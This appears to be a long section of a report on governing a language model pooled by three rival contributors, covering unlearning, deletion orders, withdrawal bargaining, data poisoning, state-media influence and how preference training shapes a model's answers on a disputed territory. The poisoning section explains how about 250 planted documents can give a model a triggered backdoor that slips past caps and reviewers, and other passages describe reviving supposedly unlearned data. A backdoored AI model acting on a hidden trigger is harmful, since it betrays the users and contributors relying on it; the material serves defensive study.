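Contributors also need to ask what counts as a record. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights, trained from the start with differential privacy at an ε of no more than 2. Google put its quality at roughly that of ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers stretches of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. A 10,000-word interview would fill a dozen or more of these stretches, so the guarantee would allow the whole interview to change the probability of a given result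 by a factor of over a billion, which is almost no protection. C should insist that each family, with all its interviews, counts as one record, and accept that this needs more noise.

### Taking data out of a trained model

If C withdraws its documents, the custodian can delete the files and train the model again without them. This is the only method that is certain to work, and it may cost as much as the original training.

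Dividing the data before training reduces the computation needed to remove a record later. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes splitting the records into shards, training a separate model on each and combining the models' predictions. To remove a record, the custodian retrains only the model for the shard that held it. Each model is trained on its shard one slice at a time, and the custodian saves the weights after each slice, so retraining can start from the weights saved before the slice containing the record.

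The saving depends on where the withdrawn records are. If the records of the 158 people who had confirmed their withdrawal from UK Biobank were scattered at random over ten shards, the chance that a particular shard contained none of them would be 0.9^158, or about 6 in 100 million. The chance that at least one of the ten shards contained none would be less than one in a million, so the custodian would almost certainly have to retrain them all. Saved slices would hardly help, because each shard would contain about 16 withdrawn records, and the first would come on average only about 6 per cent of the way through. If the custodian handled the requests one at a time, retraining a whole shard each time, it would do nearly 16 times the work of the original training.

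Grouping the data by contributor changes this. If A's documents fill five shards, B's three and C's two, the custodian can remove C's data by discarding two models, without retraining the other eight.

The drawback is that C's models never learn from anyone else's text. Much of the pool's value comes from text in related languages, as Longpre and colleagues found, and that text can't help if each language sits in its own shard. Running ten models for every answer also takes a lot of computation. FlexOlmo's removable experts reduce the first problem because they all start from the same public model. The custodian could also train on A's and B's documents first, save the weights, and add C's at the end. If C left, the custodian could go back to the saved weights, but A and B couldn't leave as easily.

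Approximate unlearning tries to avoid retraining altogether. A typical method runs training in reverse on the unwanted documents, changing the weights so that the model predicts them worse, while also training on other documents to keep the model useful. This may remove the information or only make it harder to extract.

Tests published in 2025 suggest that models often retain much of the data they are meant to forget. In *MUSE*, Shi, Lee and colleagues tried eight methods of removing news articles and the Harry Potter books from trained models. Most methods reduced the model's ability to repeat the text or answer questions about it, but all except one seriously revealed which documents the model was meant to have forgotten. The methods also tended to damage the model's general ability, and they worked poorly with repeated requests and large amounts of text. A request from C to remove a fifth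 of the pool would be about the hardest case they could face.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that forgotten material could return by accident. Quantisation rounds a model's weights so that they take up less memory, and is routinely used to run models on cheaper machines. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their usefulness retained on average 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83 per cent after rounding to four bits. The unlearning had moved the weights so little that rounding put many of them back where they started. Hu, Fu and colleagues reported in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that a little further training on loosely related text could also revive what a model had supposedly forgotten, and A has plenty of text about the same villages.

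Withdrawing data can even help reveal it. If A has kept the earlier version of the model, it can ask both versions the same questions and look for answers that changed. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on simpler models in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2021).

Differential privacy may work better than unlearning for one person in a very large pool, because the model would never depend much on that person's record. Only retraining or separate training can reliably remove C's whole archive from the model, and both require the custodian to control every copy of the weights.

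### When a regulator orders deletion

Regulators have sometimes made companies delete models as well as data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and kept pictures it had promised to delete when people deactivated their accounts. In a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, it agreed to delete the models it had developed with customers' pictures. The following year WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

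The FTC obtained these terms by settlement, so they are weaker precedents than judgments after a trial. European regulators claim a similar power. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said these regulators could order a developer to erase a model built with unlawfully processed personal data, if that was proportionate. It also rejected the assumption that a model is anonymous simply because it consists of weights.

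An order to destroy the model is a powerful deterrent because the company loses the product as well as the files. It also avoids the technical problem of finding one person's influence in the weights, since the whole model is destroyed. But it works only on someone within the regulator's jurisdiction. A's regulator is unlikely to order one of A's own ministries to destroy a model for C's benefit, and C's regulator has no power over that ministry.

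The contributors could make deletion a remedy in their agreement and let an outside arbitrator order it. They would need to reserve it for serious breaches, because deleting the shared model also punishes B. An arbitrator could first order the custodian to stop serving the model to A, which is quick to do and easy to reverse if the complaint turns out to be wrong.

### What a right to leave does to the bargain

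An equal right to withdraw can give the strongest contributor more bargaining power than the weakest. Suppose a good shared model is worth 100 to each contributor, and that A could build one worth 85 on its own while C could manage only 30. A would lose 15 by leaving, and C would lose 70. A can therefore credibly threaten to leave over a breach that does it 20 units of harm, while C would tolerate one that does it 60.

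The strength of these threats depends on how the custodian trains the model. If everyone's documents are mixed together and the agreement requires retraining after a withdrawal, C's departure leaves A and B with a large bill. That gives C some bargaining power, but it also gives A and B a strong reason to refuse C the right to withdraw. If C's documents are in separate shards, the others lose only what those documents added when C leaves. They can then grant the right more easily, and C has less to threaten them with.

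C would therefore gain more from a right to withdraw one collection while remaining a member. It could withdraw the interviews after a breach and still have a model in its own language. Its threat to withdraw them would be believable because C would lose little by doing so.

Easy departures also discourage investment. B won't pay staff to clean and label A's archive if A can remove it next month. A notice period would help, as would a rule that ordinary departures take effect only when the custodian trains the next version. C should still be able to block new uses of the interviews at once, because those uses could do damage long before the next version is due.

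The agreement must also specify what a departing contributor keeps. If A could withdraw its documents and keep the finished weights, its best plan might be to join, wait for training to end and then leave. A departing contributor should therefore lose access to the shared model, which the custodian can enforce only if it has been running the model as a service and has never handed out the weights. The party whose breach caused the departure should pay for any retraining. If the departing contributor had to pay, C, which has the least money, would be unable to leave over a breach without bearing the expense, and A could break the terms to push C into doing so.

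## Can one contributor corrupt the shared model?

A contributor can damage the shared model without breaking into anything, because the others have invited it to supply training data. It could poison the pool by planting documents that give the model a hidden behaviour. It could flood the pool with genuine but slanted text. Or it could withhold its best material and still use the finished model. Planting documents is plainly sabotage, but an honest contributor may have a one-sided archive or a good reason to withhold something.

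### A few hundred documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training text, so larger models, which train on more text, would need more poisoned documents. In this joint study, the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

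The poisoned documents created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

In the later stage of training, when developers teach a model how to answer questions, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 with little effect on the attack. A contributor that supplies only sample answers could therefore plant a backdoor too.

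If the pool holds a million documents, C supplies 200,000 of them, and 250 would be one in 800 of C's documents. Even a rule that limited each contributor to 1 per cent of the pool would let each one add 10,000 documents, 40 times as many as were needed in the experiment.

The result concerns a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text changes as training progresses, which also counts against treating 250 as a fixed threshold.

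Later work on planted opinions is somewhat reassuring. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, then gave them ordinary assistant training. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15 per cent. They also simulated an outsider who posts comments on web pages, and estimated that only about 0.13 per cent of attempts would reach a training set. That estimate offers little reassurance to A, B and C, because a contributor gives its documents directly to the custodian.

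### Flooding the web, and flooding a pool

The best-known suspected case of flooding is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time, and concluded that the network was deliberately targeting chatbots. The network grew to 6.3 million articles in 2025, according to *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026).

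Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. They repeatedly asked four chatbots the same 13 questions from locations in Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 5 per cent repeated disinformation and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, often with a warning that the claim was unverified. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in reply to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers blame these "data voids", where a chatbot can find few good sources, rather than successful manipulation.

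They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions, using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and confusing claims the chatbots repeated with claims they flagged. The last criticism may be too harsh, because The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives the audit's separate figures for claims that chatbots repeated (33.5 per cent) and debunked (48.2 per cent). NewsGuard does have a commercial interest, since it promotes its own data filters as a remedy. But 13 questions on a single day are not much evidence against it either.

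The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Sadeghi herself wrote in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) about how propaganda exploits gaps in online information. A newer test by NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR also had milder results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports that six chatbots debunked false stories from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time, and failed less often than search engines did.

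Many of these chatbots could search the web, so a false answer may have come from a search rather than from training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined training data more directly. It found that English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, increased from 37 in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 a year later. It also found that an older open model could complete an article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. But the same model could not reproduce text from another Russian campaign that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, so a page can be in the archive without leaving a detectable trace in a model.

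If data voids are the main problem, C has a difficult choice about its interviews. Keeping them out of the pool protects the families, but A's newspapers may then be the only detailed account of the villages they left, which could skew the model even if A added no false documents. C could fill the gap with published histories that identify nobody. Research cited by NPR gives this some support, finding that fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve a model's answers about false claims.

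### Withholding can do more damage than sabotage

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) used medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions to compare runs in which one member sent hostile updates with matching runs in which that member was absent. The difference between them shows how much damage the attack did beyond the loss of the member's honest data.

For skin images, losing the largest centre's data lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points under averaging rules that ignore a member's size. Attacks by that centre reduced it by only another 2.3 to 3.8 points. For heart disease, the loss of data lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 points, and the attacks added little. These were small diagnostic models, but the results suggest that A could do a lot of harm just by withholding its best archives.

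Nobody can inspect documents that a contributor withholds, so the agreement could list the collections each contributor will supply, with dates and approximate sizes, and name any that it may keep back. C's interviews would be named as an exception. If A then delivered only half its court judgments, the others could show that A had broken the agreement without having to guess at its motives.

### What records, caps and reviewers can catch

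A provenance record shows where a document came from, who supplied it and how it has since been changed. The custodian can use it to trace a bad batch to its source and remove everything else from that source. Provenance records don't protect against slant, because A's state newspapers would have complete and accurate records even if their content was slanted.

Caps can stop A from drowning out the others, especially if they limit each contributor's share of each subject as well as of the whole pool, so that A cannot supply nearly all the text about the disputed territory. But almost no cap would stop an attack like the one in the poisoning study, which used only 250 documents.

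Mutual review is more promising in a pool than on the open web. If A has planted 250 documents among 500,000, a reviewer who reads 6,000 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and a small team could read that many in a few weeks. The reviewer would still have to recognise the document, and an attacker can make it look ordinary. The planted documents may not even contain the trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites work in which the trigger never appeared explicitly in the training data.

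C would not let A's staff review its interviews, so B or an outsider would have to do it. Federated learning makes review even harder. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) points out that the coordinator cannot inspect a contributor's data or watch its training, so it cannot be sure the contributor is honest. The reviewers would need to visit each site.

Another option is to have a language model rewrite every document before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed cruder kinds of poison, such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted opinions survived. Rewriting would also standardize the everyday language that C joined the pool to preserve.

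### Robust averaging and the honest minority

In federated learning, the coordinator can limit sabotage by changing how it combines the updates. Suppose A and B send updates of 1.0 and 0.9 for one weight. The table shows how the mean and median change as C's update varies.

| C sends | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| −1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| −100 | −32.7 | 0.9 |

With the mean, C can push the weight as far as it likes. The median prevents this, which is why engineers call such methods robust. But if C is honest and −1.0 is the change that would help the model with C's language, the median is still 0.9, just as if C had sent −100. The median protects A and B from a saboteur by ignoring the contributor that differs most from them, which here is the contributor whose language the model knows least.

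Malkani found this effect with real hospital data. When the median and similar rules ignored size, they gave the least influence to whichever member sent the most unusual updates. In the heart disease group that was the smallest hospital, with 6 per cent of the data, but in the other two groups larger members lost influence. A small contributor that resembles its partners may therefore avoid this penalty.

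Giving more weight to members with more data can also let one member control the model. One centre held 53.4 per cent of the skin images, and a weighted median followed that centre. In the example, member A holds exactly half of the documents, so it would need only slightly more to dictate every model parameter.

A pool of three also has few alternatives. Krum, a rule that picks the update closest to its neighbours, needs at least five members to withstand one attacker, and the related rule Bulyan needs seven. With three members, dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging leaves only the median. Taking a median conflicts with the masks used in secure aggregation, because the coordinator needs to see each update separately.

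More elaborate rules may help, but they have the same difficulty. *ProDiGy* (2025), which proposes one, explains that differences between contributors' data make hostile updates "increasingly indistinguishable from honest updates". *LEAN* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming that all participants are honest, which A and C can hardly assume.

The same thing can happen when people filter documents. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages built by the Latvian company Tilde. Its developers excluded websites under EU sanctions but still found propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they removed whole groups of documents with keywords on geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

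Bergmanis and colleagues had a sound reason for the filter. Russian law punishes people who publicly oppose the war, so Russian web text about it is likely to be one-sided. But filtering by topic also removes text by Russians who dissented anyway, and Bergmanis and colleagues accept that they may lose social and cultural nuance. They did not test the finished model for political bias, so nobody knows how much the filter reduced it. If B and C used such a filter on A's documents, A could fairly ask why only its history was removed.

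### Evidence for a dispute panel

No averaging rule can determine from the number −1.0 alone whether C is sabotaging the model or representing a minority, so someone has to check where the number came from. The panel would need a member who reads C's language, answers to neither A nor C, and has the right to see the original documents.

The panel could also order a comparison like Malkani's, training the model with and without C's updates and keeping everything else the same. Honest updates should make the model better at predicting text in C's language, even if they make it slightly worse in A's. If the updates make the model worse in every language, including C's, the panel should suspect sabotage or a serious fault. A full comparison would be expensive for a large model, but a smaller one might settle many complaints.

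A backdoor could pass this test, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. To investigate a backdoor, the panel would need the planted documents and delivery records showing who supplied them. It could then test the suspect batch by training a small model on it, since the attack in the 2025 study worked about as well on small models as on large ones. The panel would still have to identify the trigger.

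Even strong evidence of damage doesn't prove intent, because faulty equipment or mislabelled records can produce updates that look like an attack. As with a data breach, the panel could act provisionally on weaker evidence. It could set the suspect batch aside, and expel the contributor only if it finds documents that no genuine archive would contain.

Slanted text would pass all these checks. A's newspapers are real, their records are in order, and they make the model better at A's language. A panel can rule on whether A exceeded a cap or broke a promise to deliver, but it can't determine by comparing test scores how much text presenting A's version of the border is too much.

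## Whose values does the trained model express?

The amount of A's text in the pool is only one influence on the model's answers about the border. People also choose which documents to remove and write sample answers for the model to imitate. Judges then compare the model's answers, following instructions that someone else probably wrote. C could therefore get every decision it wants about the documents and still dislike the finished model.

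### What the documents carry with them

A government that controls its press already has some influence over language models, as Waight, Yang and colleagues show in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026). They compared CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, with media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents (1.64 per cent) matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. A model learns about Chinese politics mainly from these political documents, so the overall share understates the state's influence on that subject. This is another reason to cap each contributor's share of the data on each subject.

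To measure the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's. If the documents had made no difference, about half would have been.

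The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. That should worry C, because the benefit it seeks from the pool depends on the same kind of transfer between related languages. A's newspapers could improve the model's fluency in C's language and also lead it to repeat A's account of the border. The effect would probably be weaker than in the experiment, since the pool would mix those newspapers with much other text.

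Small languages may be especially exposed to state media influence. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media make up a substantial share of web data in several of these languages, up to 17.8 per cent for Uyghur.

The collection also includes Russian and Ukrainian state media, which take opposite positions on Crimea. Russia's English-language outlets cover world affairs, while Ukraine's focus mainly on Ukraine. A side that covers more topics has more chances to make its vocabulary look ordinary.

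*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) isolates the effect of the training text more cleanly. It compares copies of one open model, Qwen3-8B, that differ only in whether they were trained on political articles from Wikipedia or from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Each copy debated users with assigned political profiles, and the researchers measured how often it adopted the user's position. The original model and the Wikipedia copy adopted the positions of users on the left more often, while the Grokipedia copy more often adopted those of users on the right, especially the radical right.

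Removing documents can change the training mixture as much as adding them. Bergmanis and colleagues justified Tilde's filtering of Russian text partly by citing a Latvian regulator's restrictions on websites with links to Russian state media. A Latvian company has good reason to respect that regulator, but if the custodian of the three-way pool adopted a blocklist from C's regulator, C's government would decide which of A's documents stayed in the training data.

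### One model, different answers in different languages

Models' answers about governments, like those about Ukraine and Taiwan, vary with the language of the question. Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons.

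A similar pattern appeared across 37 countries that each have one dominant language. Where the media were less free, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. This is only a correlation, and the countries and their languages differ in many ways besides press freedom. But training text is a plausible cause, given the Llama experiment and a test in which commercial models completed distinctive phrases from Chinese state media 3 to 10 per cent of the time.

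A pupil in A and a pupil in C might therefore ask the shared model the same question and learn two different histories without noticing. If C's reviewers test the model only in C's language, they could approve it without seeing the answers it gives people in A.

### Whose opinions do the answers match?

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the general public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ from each other on climate change.

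Training on human feedback seemed to widen the gap. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 with very conservative Americans and 0.768 with very liberal ones. Its later model text-davinci-003, trained on human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.711. The match worsened for both groups, but more for the conservatives. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match only modestly.

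*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites another early study, by Durmus and colleagues (2023), as evidence that models reflect the opinions of particular national populations. Later work has found a similar pattern. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of five GPT models with international survey data. All five came closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever country the prompt named.

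### Are survey questions a fair test?

Critics object that a model's choice between options A and B may have little to do with values. When Liu and colleagues gave survey questions to three base models, which had not yet been trained to answer questions, each chose the first option at least 94.9 per cent of the time. This casts some doubt on comparisons between base models and later ones, including those by Santurkar and colleagues. But Santurkar and colleagues' conclusions had held when they repeated their analysis with different option orders and prompts.

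Another objection is that hardly anyone uses a chatbot to fill in a survey. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages. In a separate conversation, each model rated how positive its own description was. The ratings varied with the language and the region where the model was built. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were.

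Models also differed within one country and one language. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with progressive values, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty. These companies probably train on much of the same public web, so their design choices may explain part of the difference. The paper's title claims a little more than the evidence supports, because Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so a rating reflects both how the model writes a description and how it reads one.

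Survey questions still seem to capture something about the values a model expresses. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that direct questions often produce neutral or cautious answers, and uses everyday dilemmas instead, such as a workplace decision about religion. For most of the values it covers, answers to the direct questions predicted choices in the dilemmas. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer report in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) that training on multiple-choice questions alone also shifted the answers models wrote in their own words.

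A, B and C could use survey questions to compare successive versions of their model, because a survey is easy to run and repeat. Before schools use the model, A, B and C should also have it write the kinds of text schools will ask for, such as a page on the history of the disputed territory.

### The people who write the sample answers

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to imitate sample answers to thousands of questions. Judges then compare the model's own answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that the sample answers usually influenced the model's values more than the judges' comparisons did.

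In one study, researchers trained several open models on one of two popular sets of sample answers, neither of which was assembled to teach values, then tested them on 550 questions about subjects such as abortion and immigration. In WildChat, which comes from real conversations with an earlier chatbot, 72.3 per cent of the relevant answers were neutral. In Alpaca, 67 per cent supported the position in question. Models trained on WildChat became more neutral, while those trained on Alpaca became more supportive.

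Further training on two standard collections of human preferences then changed the models' positions very little. The preferred and rejected answers in those collections differed mostly in style, so the judges' choices contained little information about values. When Bhatia and colleagues made pairs with one answer for a position and one against, some training methods shifted the model, but others barely moved it. If A writes the sample answers, C could supply half the judges, and those judges could still be choosing mostly between two versions of A's view.

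Developers often save money by having an existing model write the sample answers, which passes on that model's leanings. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of "teacher" models to favour the opinions of opposing groups of Americans. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three tests, on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. Smaller models trained on those answers picked up their teachers' leanings, even from the mathematics answers. If A offered to use its own national model to generate harmless exercises for the pool, C should first ask how A had trained that model.

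The direction of such effects isn't always predictable. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models trained to support sports teams from particular American regions. The researchers expected the models to adopt those regions' politics too. The models' political answers changed, but not in any clear partisan direction. They may simply have learned to express opinions.

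### The judges and their instructions

When the candidate answers differ in values, the choice of judges matters a great deal. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) used survey data to simulate judges and trained two copies of the same model. One copy learned from a panel of 90 per cent Democrats and 10 per cent Republicans, and the other from the reverse. Both panels judged the same answers to the same questions.

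The researchers then tested the copies on 160 new questions that divide the two parties. The copies chose different answers to 12 to 41 per cent of them, depending on the model. Some of that difference could be chance, because the researchers did not train two copies on the same panel for comparison. But the average difference followed party lines in all five runs with each of three models, which would rarely happen by chance.

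In a smaller experiment, the copies disagreed on 31.9 per cent of questions when each had its own panel and on 3.8 per cent when both learned from the general population. Törnberg and colleagues ran each condition only once, so a repeat might give different numbers. Still, if A and C each took a copy of the finished model and had their own citizens rate its answers, the copies would probably come to give different answers.

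The judges' instructions could matter as much as their nationality. If the instructions are to prefer the name in official use where the user lives, a judge from C would have to reward A's name whenever the user is in A. If they are to prefer answers that give both names, a judge from A would have to mark down an answer that uses only A's. The small team that writes such a rule could influence the model more than hundreds of judges do, provided that the judges follow it.

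Guidelines also affect how developers treat disagreement. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that judges disagreed 37 per cent of the time in one widely used collection of preferences, and researchers think much of that was random noise. A developer can reasonably average out noise in judgments about which of two synonyms sounds better, but doing the same with the name of the territory would treat C's position as an error and remove it.

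### How a majority takes nearly all the answers

Suppose judges compare two answers that are identical except that one uses A's name for the disputed territory and the other uses C's. Of their judgements, 80 per cent favour A's name. A common method first turns these judgements into scores, called rewards, with this formula:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_C))

P is the probability that a judge prefers A's name, r_A and r_C are the rewards for the two answers, and e is about 2.718. P equals 0.8 when r_A − r_C = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

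The next step trains the model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The ideal result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Here y is a possible answer and r(y) is its reward. π₀(y) is the probability that the model gives that answer before this stage of training, and π(y) is the probability afterward. Engineers call π the model's policy. ∝ means "is proportional to". β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the model move further from π₀.

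If the model starts out using both names equally often, π₀ is the same for each and cancels out. The trained model then uses A's name e^(1.39/β), or 4^(1/β), times as often as C's. At a β of 1, A's name appears four times as often, or in 80 per cent of answers, which matches the judges' preferences. At a β of 0.1, the ratio is 4^10, so C's name appears about once in a million answers. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1.

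| β | A's name, if 80% of judgements favour it | A's name, if 51% favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 60% |
| 0.01 | Practically always | 98% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that without any penalty, the model would always give the majority's preferred answer, even if the majority were only 51 per cent.

The documents enter this formula only through π₀. Suppose C had supplied so much text about the territory that the model initially used C's name 1,000 times as often as A's. With β = 0.1, the judgements would multiply the odds in A's favour by 1,048,576, and the trained model would use A's name about 1,000 times as often as C's. A minority's share of the answers need not match its share of the data or of the judgements.

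Real training often stops well short of this ideal result. Liu and colleagues trained models on survey answers in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. On questions that divide Democrats and Republicans, the models' answers were on average about 12 percentage points further from an even split than the training data. This exaggeration was smaller on questions that the training had not covered, and having the model reason before it answered also reduced it. The million-to-one figure is therefore more useful as a warning about the method than as a forecast for this pool.

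### What a lopsided model can no longer do

C might accept A's name as the default if the model could still explain C's position on request. One-sided training can also weaken that ability. Dierking and colleagues used questions about everyday decisions to train models to favour one side of six cultural divides, such as individualism versus collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, and with further training they became worse at following an explicit instruction to take the other side.

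When shown two answers, the models increasingly failed to recognise which one expressed the view they had been asked for. They were mostly not refusing. A teacher in C who asked for C's case might therefore get A's instead, with no sign that the model had misunderstood. The models' ability to argue for the other side in their own words lasted longer but also declined. These experiments were deliberately one-sided, so a model with mixed training should lose less.

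A little extra training in recognising the two views restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. C could ask for this training even after losing a vote on the default.

Changing the default is harder. Liu and colleagues found that a second round of training on sample answers, divided about equally between the two groups, made even the most lopsided models balanced again. Training on preferred and rejected answers left much of the original leaning in place, and strongly lopsided models needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to become balanced. A, B and C would do better to balance the sample answers at the start than to rely on the judges to correct an imbalance later.

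Slocum and colleagues propose changing the formula. The usual penalty keeps the model close to its starting point and also keeps its answers varied. They give each effect its own setting, so that developers can preserve variety without holding the model back in other ways. With one choice of settings, the answers follow the judges' proportions, adjusted for the model's starting point. Quality suffers if the variety setting is too high, and they found that a compromise worked best. Even exact proportions might not satisfy anyone here, since a schoolbook that used C's name on every fifth page would please neither side. The contributors would need to negotiate what the model should do instead.

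### Whoever runs the model

The operator of a finished model can change its answers without further training, by adding standing instructions to every conversation or blocking certain answers before the user sees them. If A ran the service, it could tell the model to always use A's name for the territory, and no one could detect the change by inspecting the documents, the sample answers or the judgements.

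The law may also limit the custodian's choice. China requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains. If A passed a similar law and the servers were on its territory, the custodian would have to obey it, whatever the three contributors had agreed about the model's answers.

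## How can a divided group agree on what the model should say?

Suppose a pupil asks the shared model which country the disputed territory belongs to. If A, B and C have not agreed on an answer, the training data or whoever runs the model will determine it. A, B and C have five main options.

| The model gives | Effect on A | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed answer | A gets a single text for its schools and offices, but has to soften its claim | C has to soften its claim too, and negotiates from a weaker position |
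| Both positions | C's claim reaches A's classrooms | C gets a hearing in A that it could not get alone, but its account becomes one of two |
| A refusal | A avoids a quarrel and can teach its version from its own books | C's pupils don't get A's version from the model, but nobody learns from it why the families fled |
| An answer that varies with the user | A keeps its version at home and gives up influence in C | C keeps its version at home, and pupils in A never come across it |
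| Answers from separate models | A controls its own model and can afford it | C controls its own model but has less money to train and check it |

One agreed answer may work for the date of a treaty, but A and C would have to end their dispute before they could agree on who owns the territory. If the model refuses to answer, that probably favours A, even though it looks neutral. A's side has published more about the territory, so a pupil who gets no answer is likely to find A's version elsewhere.

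Pluralistic alignment means training models to represent people with different values instead of an average of them. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms. An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers together. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.) A steerable model answers from whatever perspective someone specifies. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, which is useful for simulating a survey but would be odd in a schoolbook.

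Reporting both positions is a simple case of Overton pluralism, and its weakness is that someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. If the contributors accept too wide a range, the model creates a false balance between a well-documented event and a denial of it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the model could also state how much support each answer has, but add that current models struggled to do this. Steering the model to answer "as someone from C" may instead present C's people as having a single opinion, although C's ministry and the families in the interviews could disagree about a great deal.

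Answers that vary with the user may also deepen the division. People in A and C would each hear their own side from a model they know is shared, and might take that as confirmation that their side is right. One reply is that they already have separate schoolbooks, and that insisting on one text could wreck the pool. The objection seems strong if the model infers the user's side from their language or location, but it is much weaker if the user asks for one side's case and is told that another exists.

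Separate models don't entirely avoid the argument either. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which models for particular communities each contribute to an answer and another model summarises the results. A and C could train their community models without arguing, but they would still have to agree on the model that writes the summary.

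### Letting the public choose the principles

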